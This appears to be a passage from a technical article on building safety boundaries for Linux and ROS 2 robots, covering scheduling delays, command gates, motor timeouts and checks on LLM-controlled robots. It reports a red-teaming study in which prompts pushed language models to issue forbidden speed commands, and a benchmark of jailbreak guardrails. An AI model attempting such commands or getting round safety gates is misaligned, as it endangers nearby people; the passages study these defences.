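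In the table, the controller's longest delay on the standard kernel was more than twice as long at priority 99 as at priority 50, although a higher priority should not increase delays. A single chance delay probably explains this, because 99% of delays in the priority 99 run were no longer than 156 µs, and the longest was twelve times that.

Response-time analysis, by contrast, can give an upper limit on response time before anyone runs the system. For Linux, it would have to cover every stretch of kernel and driver code that an urgent task can't interrupt, plus the worst possible competition for memory. Without this analysis, a designer can leave a generous margin above the longest measured delay and use a watchdog to detect delays that exceed that margin.

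The robot maker's own code can also cause long delays. If a program uses memory that Linux has moved to disk, the program has to wait while Linux loads that memory back, which Kay calls slow and unpredictable. Asking for new memory can have the same effect. Kay advises programmers to reserve and lock all the memory they need before the control loop starts, to access the disk only before or after the loop, and to print to the screen only from separate threads without real-time scheduling.

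PREEMPT_RT also schedules only the processor cores, but many robots run their neural networks on a graphics processor (GPU). In *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots*, Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated a drone that used a neural network to avoid trees while flying through a forest at high speed. They added between one and ten other programs, each running its own copy of the network 15 times a second on the same GPU. With Linux's default scheduling, the drone crashed more often as they added programs. When they repeated the flights with TimeWall, a framework that reserves time on both the processor cores and the GPU for critical software, the crash rate did not rise.

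The experiment compared default scheduling with the complete framework, so it doesn't show how many crashes came from the GPU alone. It does link late computation to collisions, at least in simulation.

### How ROS 2 chooses what to run

A ROS 2 program consists mainly of callbacks, functions that run when a timer expires or a message arrives. When Linux runs the program, a part of ROS 2 called the executor chooses the next callback. By default, the executor runs all callbacks on one thread. Linux can give this thread a high priority, but it can't prioritize a stop callback over an image-processing callback within the thread.

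Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, describe how the standard executor works:

1. It checks which callbacks are ready and puts them in a list called the wait set. This moment is a polling point.
2. It runs the callbacks in the wait set one at a time. Timers go first, then callbacks for messages. Within each type, the order is that in which the program created them.
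3. Each callback runs until it finishes. A callback that becomes ready in the meantime has to wait for the next polling point.
4. When the wait set is empty, the executor polls again.

Casini and three colleagues first worked this out in 2019 and found that it matched no scheduling method that real-time researchers had studied. It has also changed between versions. The order above applies to releases from 2020 to 2024, and later development versions have moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival.

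### A stop message behind two slow callbacks

Suppose one executor handles three callbacks. One processes camera images and takes 30 ms, another updates a map and takes 50 ms, and the third stops the arm.

1. At 0 ms, the executor polls and finds that the image and map callbacks are ready.
2. Just afterwards, a stop message arrives. It isn't in the wait set.
3. At 30 ms, the image callback finishes and the map callback starts.
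4. At 80 ms, the map callback finishes. The executor polls again and finds the stop message.

The stop callback therefore waits at least 80 ms. By then, a new image and new map data may have arrived too. If the program created those callbacks first, both run again before the stop callback, which then starts after 160 ms. That is the longest possible wait in this example, because the wait set contains each callback at most once. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, a person and the arm get 21 cm closer in 80 ms and 42 cm in 160 ms.

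PREEMPT_RT can't shorten this wait. It could reduce a kernel delay of several milliseconds to 0.2 ms, but the executor would still finish the image and map callbacks before it checked for the stop message.

A stop needs its own topic, or named message channel, because the delay can be much longer if it shares one with ordinary motion commands. The executor handles one message per topic between polls. If four older commands are waiting and each round takes 80 ms, they delay the stop by another 320 ms. Keeping only the newest message avoids the queue, but a later motion command can then overwrite the stop before the arm has acted on it.

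Timer callbacks are also delayed. Suppose the program has a speed check that should run every 10 ms. While the image and map callbacks take 80 ms, the timer expires eight times, but the executor runs the check only once, after they finish. The robot therefore moves for about 80 ms at a time without a speed check.

### What better executors can do

A simple improvement is to give the stop callback its own executor, on its own thread with a high real-time priority. Linux can then interrupt the image callback to run the stop callback.

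Switching to ROS 2's multi-threaded executor is less reliable. By default, it never runs two callbacks from the same node (a component of a ROS 2 program) at once, so extra threads don't help unless the programmer changes how the callbacks are grouped. Switching can even make matters worse. Casini and colleagues report that Teper and others found settings in which high-priority callbacks keep returning to the list and a low-priority one never runs. Teper's group proposed a correction and proved that it prevents this.

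Researchers can also calculate a program's longest delay from sensor to motor, much as response-time analysis does for an RTOS. Teper and others used such a calculation to choose better settings for an autonomous racing car's software, which cut the calculated maximum delay by up to 50% and the longest measured delay by about 20%. But the result is only as accurate as the run times used in the calculation, and most methods cover only part of the system. Of the twelve methods that the survey compares in detail, seven leave out message delivery through the middleware, and only three account for both delivery and the operating system.

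Other researchers have replaced the executor. Some replacements always run the most urgent callback that is ready, which shortens its wait, but it must still wait for a running callback to finish. Others give every callback its own thread and let Linux decide which thread runs, so an urgent callback can interrupt a slow one. In the example, this would cut the stop callback's wait from 80 ms to roughly the kernel's delay. Most of these executors are research software for older versions of ROS 2.

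The official version has changed more slowly. A release in May 2026 added an executor that puts events in a queue as they happen. The ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* reports that it uses 10% to 15% less processor time, but this doesn't limit delay. According to a later post on the developers' forum, *Proposal*, the polling executors were still the default, and the new executor's queue could grow without bound. A stop message could then have to wait behind any number of events. An older edition of the ROS 2 documentation's *About Executors* says that the standard executors are not suitable for real-time applications.

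Micro-ROS runs on microcontrollers, usually on top of an RTOS. Its executor runs callbacks in an order the programmer fixes in advance. It can also copy all the inputs at the start of each cycle, as a PLC does, so that every callback works with the same data. It doesn't normally interrupt a callback, but an experimental version gives each callback a thread with its own RTOS priority. The microcontroller exchanges messages with the rest of the robot through a program on a larger computer, typically running Linux. A stop command from elsewhere in the robot may therefore arrive late, even if the microcontroller can carry out its own stop decisions on time.

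Robots that control their motors from Linux often use ros2_control, a ROS 2 framework that reads the sensors, updates the controllers and sends the motor commands in a regular loop. This loop has its own thread, so a slow image callback doesn't delay it. But a controller receives messages from other programs through callbacks, which an executor still has to run, so the joints can keep moving smoothly while a stop message waits.

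### Messages between programs

In the example, the stop message had already reached the program. To get there, a message has to pass through the middleware, which in ROS 2 is usually an implementation of a standard called DDS. In Fast DDS, a common implementation, the sending callback can either wait until the message has gone, which can delay the sender, or hand it to a separate thread. If it uses a separate thread, the message waits until Linux runs that thread, and it may also wait for a receiving thread at the other end.

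If these threads have ordinary priorities, a busy computer can delay an urgent message even when the sender and receiver have high priorities. The survey describes a framework by Kim and others that matches the priorities in the program, the middleware and the kernel. Researchers have also worked out ways to calculate the longest delivery delay in Fast DDS. Each calculation depends on the exact settings and on known run times for the threads.

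No such calculation can guarantee delivery over an unreliable network. If a radio link drops the stop message, ROS 2 can either abandon it or resend it, and resending helps only once the link works. A ROS 2 robot that stops only when it receives a stop message keeps moving if that message is lost. PROFIsafe instead stops the machine when valid messages don't arrive in time.

Programs that combine data from several sensors can add another delay. A person detector may need a camera image and a laser scan from about the same moment, so ROS 2 offers filters that match messages from different sensors. Wu and others found that one of these filters can cause unbounded delays in some situations. A stop message might then come too late because the program had not received a matching pair of measurements.

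### A safety certificate for Linux

Linux is hard to certify for safety because its developers did not write it under a safety standard. The Linux Foundation's ELISA project works on methods for making a safety case for Linux, but it does not certify products.

The software company Red Hat announced in May 2025 that its In-Vehicle Operating System had achieved certification for cars. The certification company exida assessed it against ISO 26262 at ASIL B, on a scale from A to D where D is the strictest. QNX's safety RTOS has certification evidence for ASIL D.

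The certificate is for a "safety element out of context", which means that exida assessed the operating system without a particular car in mind. The carmaker must check that the car meets a list of assumptions. Red Hat sets several other conditions:

- The hardware must be on an approved list. In 2025, Red Hat named one chip within the safety scope, the Renesas R-Car S4.
- Carmakers must install Red Hat's signed packages and may not build the system from source code themselves.
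- They must compile safety-critical programs with an approved compiler.
- Those programs may use only the certified parts of the system, which include selected kernel functions and a reduced set of standard C libraries.

Within these limits, safety-critical programs and ordinary ones can share a single Linux kernel. This relies on Linux more than a virtual safety PLC does, because the PLC's safety argument doesn't depend on Linux working correctly. Red Hat uses PREEMPT_RT to bound delays, but its product page doesn't give the maximum delay. A designer who needs that figure to calculate the separation distance would have to establish it for the actual hardware and programs.

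A robot maker can't assume that an ASIL B certificate satisfies ISO 10218, which states its requirements as PL and SIL. Red Hat does not list ROS 2 among the certified components, so a stop function that depends on a ROS 2 executor would need separate safety evidence for the executor and for the middleware that delivers its messages.

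## Building a boundary when only Linux and ROS 2 are available

A small team building a mobile robot may not have a certified operating system or the money for a safety PLC. It can still build an execution boundary from ordinary parts, but it could not claim a performance level for the result.

For example, a wheeled delivery robot might drive at up to 1 m/s and brake at 1 m/s². Its only computer runs Linux and ROS 2. A planner, which may be a learned policy, publishes a target speed 50 times a second. A motor controller, a separate circuit board with its own small processor, receives speeds over a cable and turns the wheels.

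### Five layers inside Linux

The main part of the design is a small program, here called the gate, that checks every speed before sending it to the motor controller. The other layers stop programs from going round the gate, detect a dead planner and keep the gate running on time:

| Layer | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gate can open the motor connection | A forgotten test script tries to drive the motors | A program with administrator rights opens the connection anyway |
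| The gate checks each command's age, range and rate of change | The planner asks for 50 m/s, or sends a two-second-old plan | The planner drives into a person at a permitted speed |
| Access control on the command topic | A second program sends speeds to the gate | The authorised program sends a wrong speed |
| A heartbeat from the planner | The planner crashes or hangs | The planner keeps running and keeps making mistakes |
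| Real-time priority and a reserved core for the gate | Vision software overloads the processor | A faulty driver blocks the reserved core |

The first layer uses ordinary Linux permissions. Linux represents a serial port as a file, so the team can assign that file to a user account that only the gate uses. A CAN bus needs a different method because Linux treats it as a network interface, which any program can normally use. The team can move that interface into a network namespace, a separate set of connections that other programs can't see.

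### What the gate checks

The gate should measure a command's age from the time of the sensor reading it was based on. Otherwise a planner could keep sending an old plan with fresh timestamps, and every command would pass the age check.

A common mistake in the range check is to let through NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false, so a gate that rejects speeds above 1 m/s lets NaN through. Accepting only speeds from 0 to 1 m/s prevents this.

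The rate check limits how much the speed can rise between commands. At 50 commands a second, an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² allows a rise of 0.02 m/s per command. The limit should apply only to speeding up, so that the gate never delays a stop.

The team can build the gate on ros2_control, but its defaults need checking. Its *diff_drive_controller*, for robots that steer by turning two wheels at different speeds, leaves all speed and acceleration limits unset by default. ros2_control also has a later check that can limit each joint's command just before it goes to the hardware. According to ros2_control's *Controller Manager*, this check is on by default in the development version but off in the older release Jazzy. Developers can also turn it off for a single joint. The team can see which limits are active for each joint in a startup message, according to ros2_control's page on joint limits.

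This check reduces an excessive command to the nearest permitted value, so an absurd command of 50 m/s makes the robot drive at full speed. Refusing such a command and stopping the robot would be safer, because a planner that outputs 50 m/s has probably failed.

### The Nav2 collision monitor

None of these checks uses information about obstacles. Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2, includes a *Collision Monitor* that does, taking laser scans or other distance data directly from the sensors without going through the planner's map. The developer draws zones around the robot. If more than a set number of measured points fall inside a zone, the monitor stops the robot or reduces its speed. In another mode, it estimates the time to a collision and slows the robot to keep that time above a minimum.

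Processing takes 4 to 5 ms for a 360-point scan and up to about 21 ms for a 24,000-point cloud. At 1 m/s, the robot moves only 2 cm in 21 ms. A scanner that delivers ten scans a second can add up to 100 ms of delay, and a busy ROS 2 executor can add more.

Nav2's documentation compares the monitor to a certified safety scanner, but says the monitor runs on the ordinary processor and provides no hard real-time safety certification. A follow-up to the Nav2 Working Group's meeting notes of 31 August 2023 adds that the monitor "should not be interpreted as providing formal safety promises". The monitor is suitable as an extra layer on robots without certified sensors.

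A thin object such as a chair leg may produce too few points in the stop zone to trigger a stop. The robot also moves again as soon as the points disappear, even if a person has only stepped into a spot that the sensor doesn't cover.

### Who may send commands

The monitor sits between the planner and the gate, so it helps only if the planner can't send speeds straight to the gate. ROS 2 can enforce this with signed permission files. ROS 2's *Setting access controls* shows a file that lists the topics a program may publish to and denies everything else. The team would allow only the collision monitor to publish to the gate's topic.

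This protection is easy to leave off by accident. According to the ROS 2 security overview, security is off by default, even when the security files are in place. Once a developer switches it on, a program with faulty security files still starts without protection unless the developer also sets the strategy to "Enforce". A gate with a missing certificate could therefore accept speeds from any sender. Each program also needs its own user account, because a program that can read the monitor's private key can pose as the monitor.

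Permissions don't show whether a program is the approved version. A developer's 2026 forum post, *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, presents RLSOK, a tool that compares the running software and controller settings with an approved baseline just before a command goes out. When the developer swapped the active controller for another on the same joints, the tool reported that it would block the command. That test used simulated hardware and sent no motion commands. The developer says RLSOK does not replace emergency stops or safety PLCs.

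### A heartbeat that proves something

A heartbeat is a message that the planner sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If the messages stop, the gate halts the robot.

According to ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings*, a developer can declare the longest expected gap between messages (the deadline), how long a message remains valid (its lifespan) and how often a program must show that it is alive. These durations are unspecified by default, which usually means infinite. If a developer sets a deadline and the planner misses it, ROS 2 only triggers a callback, and the robot stops only if the developer has written that callback to stop it. The callback may also have to wait for slow callbacks to finish. The gate should therefore check the time of the last heartbeat against the clock in every cycle of its own loop.

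In the automatic setting, a message from any of a planner's publishers counts as a sign of life for all of them. If planning hangs, the planner could still appear healthy because it publishes diagnostics. It is better to send the heartbeat after each completed planning cycle, with a number that goes up by one each time.

ROS 2 also keeps the last ten messages on a topic by default. At 50 commands a second, the gate would have to process 0.2 seconds of old speed commands after a pause. A queue length of one avoids this.

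### Keeping the gate on time

The last layer gives the gate a real-time priority and its own processor core, preferably on a PREEMPT_RT kernel. The main loop of ros2_control runs 100 times a second by default and requests priority 50, but Linux grants that priority only if the user account has permission. The gate needs a slightly higher priority, because 50 is also the default for PREEMPT_RT's device threads.

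Another setting ties the loop to one core but does not keep other programs off it, so the team has to exclude them separately. If a cycle takes too long, ros2_control prints a warning and carries on. A gate meant to protect people should count late cycles and stop the robot after a few in a row.

ros2_control can also switch to a fallback controller when the active one reports an error. A controller that hangs reports nothing, and because it normally runs inside the same loop, it can block the whole loop.

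All five layers depend on Linux. If the kernel freezes, the gate, the collision monitor and the heartbeat check freeze with it, and the motor controller may keep turning the wheels at the last speed it received. The wheels may also keep turning if a cable breaks or the computer loses power.

### A timeout in the motor controller

Early users of the ODrive, a motor controller popular with hobbyists and small robot makers, had this problem. In the forum thread *Communication Watchdog*, Belanger pointed out that the ODrive kept following its last instruction if the computer crashed, so a vehicle could hit a wall or a person at full speed. Another user had already needed to emergency-stop a large robot after losing communication. A third reported a robot that started moving out of control because of a broken wire.

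Belanger proposed a command timeout and wrote the first version. If no new command arrives within a set time, the motor controller stops driving the motor. The timer runs on the controller's own processor, so it still works when Linux is frozen.

For a robot moving at speed v, with a timeout t and a braking rate a, the stopping distance is:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

The delivery robot needs 0.5 m to brake. A 500 ms timeout adds 0.5 m, for a total of 1.0 m, while a 100 ms timeout gives a total of 0.6 m. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the extra 400 ms reduces the distance between them by a little over a metre.

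Default timeouts vary widely. Mecademic's *SetVelTimeout*, for the company's robot arms, gives 50 ms for speed commands. MAB Robotics' *Safety* gives 250 ms for its motor drives. The two-wheel controller in ros2_control uses 500 ms, and ros2_control's *steering_controllers_library*, for robots that steer like cars, uses one second. Hello Robot's mobile robot Stretch also stops its base after one second without a command, according to the forum post *Watchdog on joint velocity*. Applied to the delivery robot, with the same braking each time, these timeouts give:

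| Timeout | Default in | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Mecademic arms | 0.55 m |
| 250 ms | MAB Robotics drives | 0.75 m |
| 500 ms | ros2_control, two-wheel drive | 1.0 m |
| 1 s | ros2_control, car-like steering; Stretch | 1.5 m |

Example settings can be less safe than the defaults. ros2_control's *mecanum_drive_controller*, for robots whose wheels also let them move sideways, has a default command timeout of zero, so each command lasts for a single update. But one configuration in its example file sets the timeout to five seconds. If a team copied this value to the delivery robot, the robot's stopping distance would be 5.5 m.

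The ros2_control timeouts stop the robot when the planner crashes, but they run on Linux, so they can't stop it when the kernel freezes. The team also needs a timeout in the motor controller.

### What happens when the timeout expires

The distances in the table assume that the robot brakes. MAB Robotics' drives instead switch off their power stage, and one ODrive user found that the motors coasted after the timeout. With a 100 ms timeout, the delivery robot would travel 2.6 m instead of 0.6 m if friction alone slowed it at 0.2 m/s², and on a slope it might not stop at all. A better option is mjbots' moteus controller, which damps the motion after a timeout and then ignores new commands until it receives an explicit stop command, as *moteus reports mode 11* explains. This keeps the robot from suddenly driving off when the computer recovers.

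Which messages reset the timer also matters. In earlier ODrive firmware, any message on the CAN bus reset it, according to ODrive's firmware changelog. A program that only requested the battery voltage could therefore have kept the motors running after the gate had crashed. In newer firmware, only messages such as speed and torque commands reset the timer. The same mistake can occur on Linux if a separate thread in the gate keeps resending the last speed, because that thread would keep resetting the timer after the checks had hung. The gate should therefore run its checks and send the command in the same loop.

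Teams are often tempted to disable the timeout. One user's ODrives timed out every time the robot started because ROS took several seconds to load. The mjbots guide exists because so many users hit the timeout when they switch from manual tests to their own program. It explains how to disable the timer but recommends sending commands regularly and, if necessary, setting a longer limit.

A motor controller can also enforce its own limits. MAB Robotics' drives store maximum values for torque, speed and position, which apply even if the gate fails. But the speed limit has no effect when the computer commands torque directly. The gate should therefore never use that mode, and the team should check whether other programs can switch to it.

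### Watchdogs and emergency stops

Many computers have a hardware watchdog, a circuit that restarts the computer if a program stops resetting it. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) describes how Linux uses it. The timeout is a whole number of seconds, so the delivery robot can travel at least a metre before the restart begins. Restarting the computer doesn't stop the motors either. The watchdog is useful for getting the robot working again after something else has stopped it.

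With some drivers, the watchdog turns off when the program that resets it closes the connection. Linux closes the connection if that program crashes, so a crash also turns off the watchdog. The "nowayout" setting keeps the watchdog running.

A separate timer circuit can cut the motor power even if the motor controller fails to act on its own timeout. The gate sends the circuit a pulse in every cycle, and if the pulses stop, the circuit opens a relay that cuts the power. Some robot computers come with a similar monitor. Besides its safety island, NVIDIA's IGX Thor platform has a separate microcontroller that monitors for faults and triggers a safety response.

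A wired emergency stop still works when the computer and the motor controller have both failed. But if somebody takes two seconds to press the button, the robot travels 2 m before it begins to slow down, and then it coasts unless it has brakes that engage when they lose power.

A bumper switch in the same circuit can stop the robot without waiting for a person to act, but it works only on contact. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot would keep pushing forward for half a metre under full braking. At 0.3 m/s, it would stop within 4.5 cm, which a soft bumper could absorb. For a robot without certified sensors, a low speed near people may therefore be the most effective protection.

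### Should the middleware enforce the limits?

A team that uses a learned policy has to write and maintain most of this gate itself. Lee, Chae and Park (2026) argue in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* that the middleware should provide the gate, so that each team doesn't have to build its own.

They reason that a learned policy disturbs a robot in three ways at once. Its commands change the motion, its varying computation time disrupts the processor's schedule, and its messages take up network capacity. The operating system controls the processor but has no information about which commands are safe. The network software controls message delivery, and the application mainly controls the commands. Only the middleware has settings that affect all three.

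In their design, whoever deploys the policy attaches a short file of limits to it, and the middleware enforces these in three ways. Projection checks each output at the moment when the policy publishes it. Isolation confines the policy to a reserved share of the processor and the network. Transfer hands control to a simpler, verified controller when a check fails, much as in the Simplex architecture. The example file for a mobile robot contains the limits below:

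| Mechanism | Limits in the example file | What ROS 2 has today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Forward speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s; commands at most 5 ms old | Message types, and permitted ranges for a program's settings | A check on the values in each message |
| Isolation | 8 ms of computation, 100 times a second; messages of at most 4,096 bytes | Separate settings for callbacks and for the network | One reservation that covers both and rejects combinations that don't fit |
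| Transfer | A score for how unfamiliar the scene is, at most 0.7 | Operating states for programs, and notices of missed deadlines | An automatic switch to the fallback, and a rule for switching back |

ROS 2 can thus already express many of the limits, but the developer has to enforce them. For example, when somebody changes a program's maximum-speed setting, ROS 2 checks that the new value is within the permitted range, but it doesn't check the speeds that the program then publishes.

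Lee and colleagues illustrate the need with a steering command that is safe in itself but arrives late because the policy took too long to compute it. The safety filter passes the command and the scheduler detects a late task, but neither triggers the fallback. The gate in this section would refuse that command because it checks age as well as range, so the example doesn't show that the check has to be in the middleware. The stronger reasons for putting it there are that a standard file could be reused on different robots, and that a joint reservation could reject an overloaded configuration before the robot moves. The gate detects commands only after they are late.

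The paper offers a design, "not a finished system", and reports no experiments. Some pieces already exist, including a tool cited by Lee and colleagues that manages graphics processors for ROS 2 and reduced the delay of safety-critical work by up to 91%. Open questions include how often the middleware can check messages on a robot that sends a thousand commands a second, and how long the policy must behave well before it regains control. Lee and colleagues also propose a benchmark that would keep the policy the same and vary the software around it, to show how much each contributes to a robot's safety.

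The limits may be hard to set. For a large neural network, the 8 ms in the example could only be estimated from measurements. The unfamiliarity score comes from the policy itself, so if the policy is confidently wrong in a strange scene, the score stays low and the system never switches to the fallback.

### Failures the middleware can't see

Middleware can't enforce a limit on what happens in a layer it doesn't observe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and give two examples. A network card can send large messages ahead of small ones, so a short, urgent command arrives late even though ROS 2 published it on time. An attacker can also exploit the process ROS 2 programs use to find each other.

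On the delivery robot, a program can also bypass projection by opening the motor cable directly, because it then publishes no ROS 2 message for projection to check. A check in the publishing software runs inside the policy's own program, so another program could send messages without being checked. A kernel freeze would also stop the fallback controller.

The objection is decisive if the middleware is the robot's last safeguard, but much weaker if a motor controller with its own timeout and limits comes after it. Projection and isolation could then prevent many bad commands and unnecessary stops, while the motor controller would handle failures that stop Linux.

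### Testing the boundary by breaking it

The only way to find out whether these layers work together is to cause each failure on purpose and measure how long the robot takes to stand still. Suppose the gate and the motor controller both have a timeout of 100 ms, and both then brake at 1 m/s². At full speed, the tests should give these results:

| Test | What should stop the robot | Time to standstill |
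|---|---|---|
| Overload the processor, then send a stop command | The gate | 1.0 s plus the delay to be measured |
| Kill the planner | The gate's heartbeat check | About 1.1 s |
| Kill the gate | The motor controller's timeout | About 1.1 s |
| Unplug the motor cable | The motor controller's timeout | About 1.1 s |
| Freeze the kernel | The motor controller's timeout | About 1.1 s |

The overload should resemble the robot's heaviest real workload, with intensive calculations, memory traffic, camera streams and a busy graphics processor all at once. A test that only runs calculations may miss the driver or memory delays that matter most.

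The team should stop the gate in more than one way during the test. Stopping a program from the keyboard often lets it run its shutdown code, which may switch off the motors and make the test look successful. A forced kill skips that code. Pausing the program tests a third case, in which its connection to the motor controller stays open but no commands arrive.

The network test should include every link. If the laser scanner's cable comes loose, the collision monitor must stop the robot instead of treating the missing scans as clear space. If an operator can control the robot over Wi-Fi, the team should also test cutting that connection while the robot is moving.

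The team can imitate a freeze by crashing the kernel with a Linux debugging command, or by cutting the computer's power while the motors stay on. The computer may restart by itself after a crash, so the test should continue until Linux is running again, to check that the robot doesn't drive off.

The first tests should be done with the wheels off the ground. Later tests need the heaviest load and steepest slope expected in use, since both lengthen braking. The robot's log can't time a kernel freeze because logging stops when the kernel does. A phone filming at 240 frames per second works independently of the robot and is accurate to about 4 ms.

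The team should trigger each failure many times, at random moments. After 30 successful stops, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one stop in ten will fail. The team should also repeat the tests after software updates, which can restore a default timeout or switch off a limit.

The stop zone around the robot should then be sized from the longest time measured, plus a margin. If one test in the series takes 1.3 seconds instead of 1.1 because the timeout triggered late, the robot travels 0.8 m, and a zone sized for 0.6 m is too small.

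## Robots whose limits exist only in application software

When Linux froze on the delivery robot, the motor controller could still stop the wheels. A software-only robot has no such device to enforce its added limits, so the protection they provide depends on the application code and the hardware it controls.

### Prompts, rule checks and second models

A builder can write limits into the model's prompt, check the model's commands against fixed rules, or have a second model judge them.

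*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) combines a prompt with rules. It lets a language model call ROS 2 functions, for example to set a speed or a navigation goal. Before sending a command, the software checks it against a speed limit of 1 m/s, a turning limit and a list of permitted functions. Without the list, the model could move the robot through a function that the speed check doesn't cover. If the software rejects a command, it returns the reason so that the model can try something else.

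The researchers used a set of prompts to urge four models from early 2026 to make a small wheeled robot exceed its limits. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden command in 9 of 100 runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 43. The rule check blocked every attempt. When the researchers removed the numerical limits from GPT-5.2's prompt but kept the check, the rate rose from 9% to 12%. In a rival framework called ROSA, the rate was 14% with the limits in the prompt and 22% without. The samples are too small to confirm either difference, but stating the limits in the prompt probably makes forbidden commands rarer, though it can't block them.

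A rule check can block them only if somebody has written the right rule. This check would let the robot drive into a person at 0.9 m/s. Cardenas and colleagues say the check is not a safety certificate and leave collision avoidance to other layers. They offer an optional guard that blocks forward motion when a laser scanner detects something within 0.35 m. But a robot that brakes like the delivery robot needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, so at full speed the guard would act too late.

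A second model can judge situations for which nobody wrote a rule. SAFER, a system covered in the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), runs a safety model alongside the planner and uses another model to score the plans. However, such models can be inaccurate. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven vision-language models on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a robot violating an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle". The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe images. Five models detected less than 10% of the violations. Another detected 85.6% but also flagged almost two-thirds of the safe images.

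Newer models may do better, but a robot that checked one image a second and wrongly flagged 4.8% of them would stop needlessly about every 21 seconds.

### What the code is connected to

Suppose a hobbyist connects a Raspberry Pi to a bare motor board, a circuit that passes battery current to the motors according to the signal on its input pins. The board has no speed limit or timeout, and it can't reject commands. If one line of Python limits the speed to 30%, that line is the whole execution boundary. Any other program with access to the pins can bypass it, including one that the language model has written and run itself. If the Python program crashes, the motors may keep turning.

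The same Python program could instead send targets to an industrial arm such as the UR10e. The arm's own controller enforces safety-rated limits on speed, force and position, which an engineer configures separately and the AI program can't change. The limits in the Python code then add to a boundary that already exists:

| What goes wrong | Bare motor board | Industrial arm with certified limits |
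|---|---|---|
| The model asks for a dangerous speed | Only the application code can refuse | The arm's controller also enforces its limit |
| The application code crashes | The motors may keep turning | The arm stays within its limits |
| The model picks up the wrong bottle | Only the application code can refuse | Only the application code can refuse |

As with a safety PLC, the certified limits apply only to what the controller measures, so an arm holding a knife could be dangerous even while it stays below its speed limit.

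Many commercial robots fall between these two cases. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) used language models to control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with built-in walking functions. Such functions control the legs so that the language model doesn't have to, but they are not safety functions.

TypeGo evaluates simple rules 100 times a second so that the robot can react quickly. A user might write that the robot should step back half a metre when anything comes within 0.2 m. A language model translates the rule into Python in advance, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the model when the rule applies. But the rules ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi, so a frozen laptop or a lost connection would disable them. The 0.2 m in the example also leaves hardly any time for braking, because a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s cover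 that distance in 77 ms.

*A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* describes a gate designed to sit on top of a device's own safety function. The gate checks each proposed action against the device's declared abilities, and the device's certified stop, if it has one, keeps working independently of the model. Its developer, Julio, ran it on a ROS 2 robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner. The gate could be a useful extra layer on an industrial arm, but it could be the only safeguard on a bare motor board.

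Another forum user replied that the danger often isn't apparent from the text of an instruction, so a check should examine the action. Julio's gate does this. The user also asked for the gate's false-alarm rate, because a check they had built went off in about 4% of harmless runs. Julio offered to share figures privately but did not post any.

### How long the models and checks take

A learned policy's reaction time depends heavily on the computer that runs it. Nguyen and colleagues ran their cup-moving policy on the UR10e with four different computers. They measured the round trip, which is the time from sending an observation to receiving the next 25 actions:

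| Computer | Round trip | Actions per second, including waiting | Age of the observation when the last action ends | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an NVIDIA graphics processor | 111 ms | 17.7 | 1.4 s | 15 of 20 |
| Mac Mini | 582 ms | 12.8 | 1.8 s | 12 of 20 |
| Intel i9 processor alone | 2,164 ms | 7.1 | 3.4 s | 12 of 20 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 processor alone | 3,653 ms | 5.0 | 4.9 s | 14 of 20 |

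Each age in the table is the round-trip time plus the 1.25 seconds the arm needs to carry out 25 actions. On the slowest computer, the observation is 4.9 seconds old by the time the arm finishes the movement based on it, which is long enough for a person to walk almost 8 m.

The success rates do not reflect this danger. All 27 failures happened when the arm released the cup, whichever computer ran the policy. In a separate test on another robot, Nguyen and colleagues added delays of up to two seconds, and the robot still succeeded in nine or ten of every ten attempts. The objects in these scenes hardly moved, so they were still in place when the robot acted, whereas a person would have moved.

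Checks that use language models can be slow too. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much processing time several of them added to each simulated task, on average:

| Kind of check | Added time per task |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | practically none |
| One call to a specially trained model per check (Llama Guard, EM-BGuard) | 0.12–0.60 s |
| A model adapts the rules to each scene (RoboGuard) | 7.59 s |
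| Several models debate the instruction (MADRA) | 9.72 s |
| A model reasons about every action (RoboSafe) | 22.81 s |

A task can include many checks, so a single check may take less time than the table shows. But only the fixed rules are clearly fast enough to check commands to a moving joint.

Tabbara and colleagues tried to build a filter that follows written instructions and still keeps up with a robot taking 20 actions a second, which leaves 50 ms for each. It works in three steps:

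1. A large neural network converts the camera images, the robot's own measurements and the instruction into a list of numbers.
2. A small network, called the critic, estimates how close the robot would come to violating the instruction if it took the proposed action and then did its best to stay safe.
3. If the estimate is too low, the filter replaces the action.

The simplest replacement is the action that another small network scores as safest. This version takes about 43 ms, almost all of it for the first step. The version in the main experiments generates up to 200 candidate actions and chooses the acceptable one closest to the original, so that the robot can continue its task. That takes about 220 ms, more than four times the available 50 ms. The simulator paused while the filter ran, so the published collision rates do not account for any harm from this delay.

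The slower version reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46% in a pick-and-place task and from 84% to 72% in a wiping task. The faster version did slightly better, at 44% and 66%, so the extra time didn't improve safety in these tasks. Both versions often prevented the robot from finishing its task. The 43 ms figure is an average over 100 steps, so a designer still wouldn't know how often the faster version takes more than 50 ms.

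### A fast filter under a slow check

The usual answer is two checks that run at different speeds. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "decision gate" that checks whether a plan makes sense and an "action gate" that limits each command just before the robot carries it out. The action gate can use geometry alone, which makes it fast.

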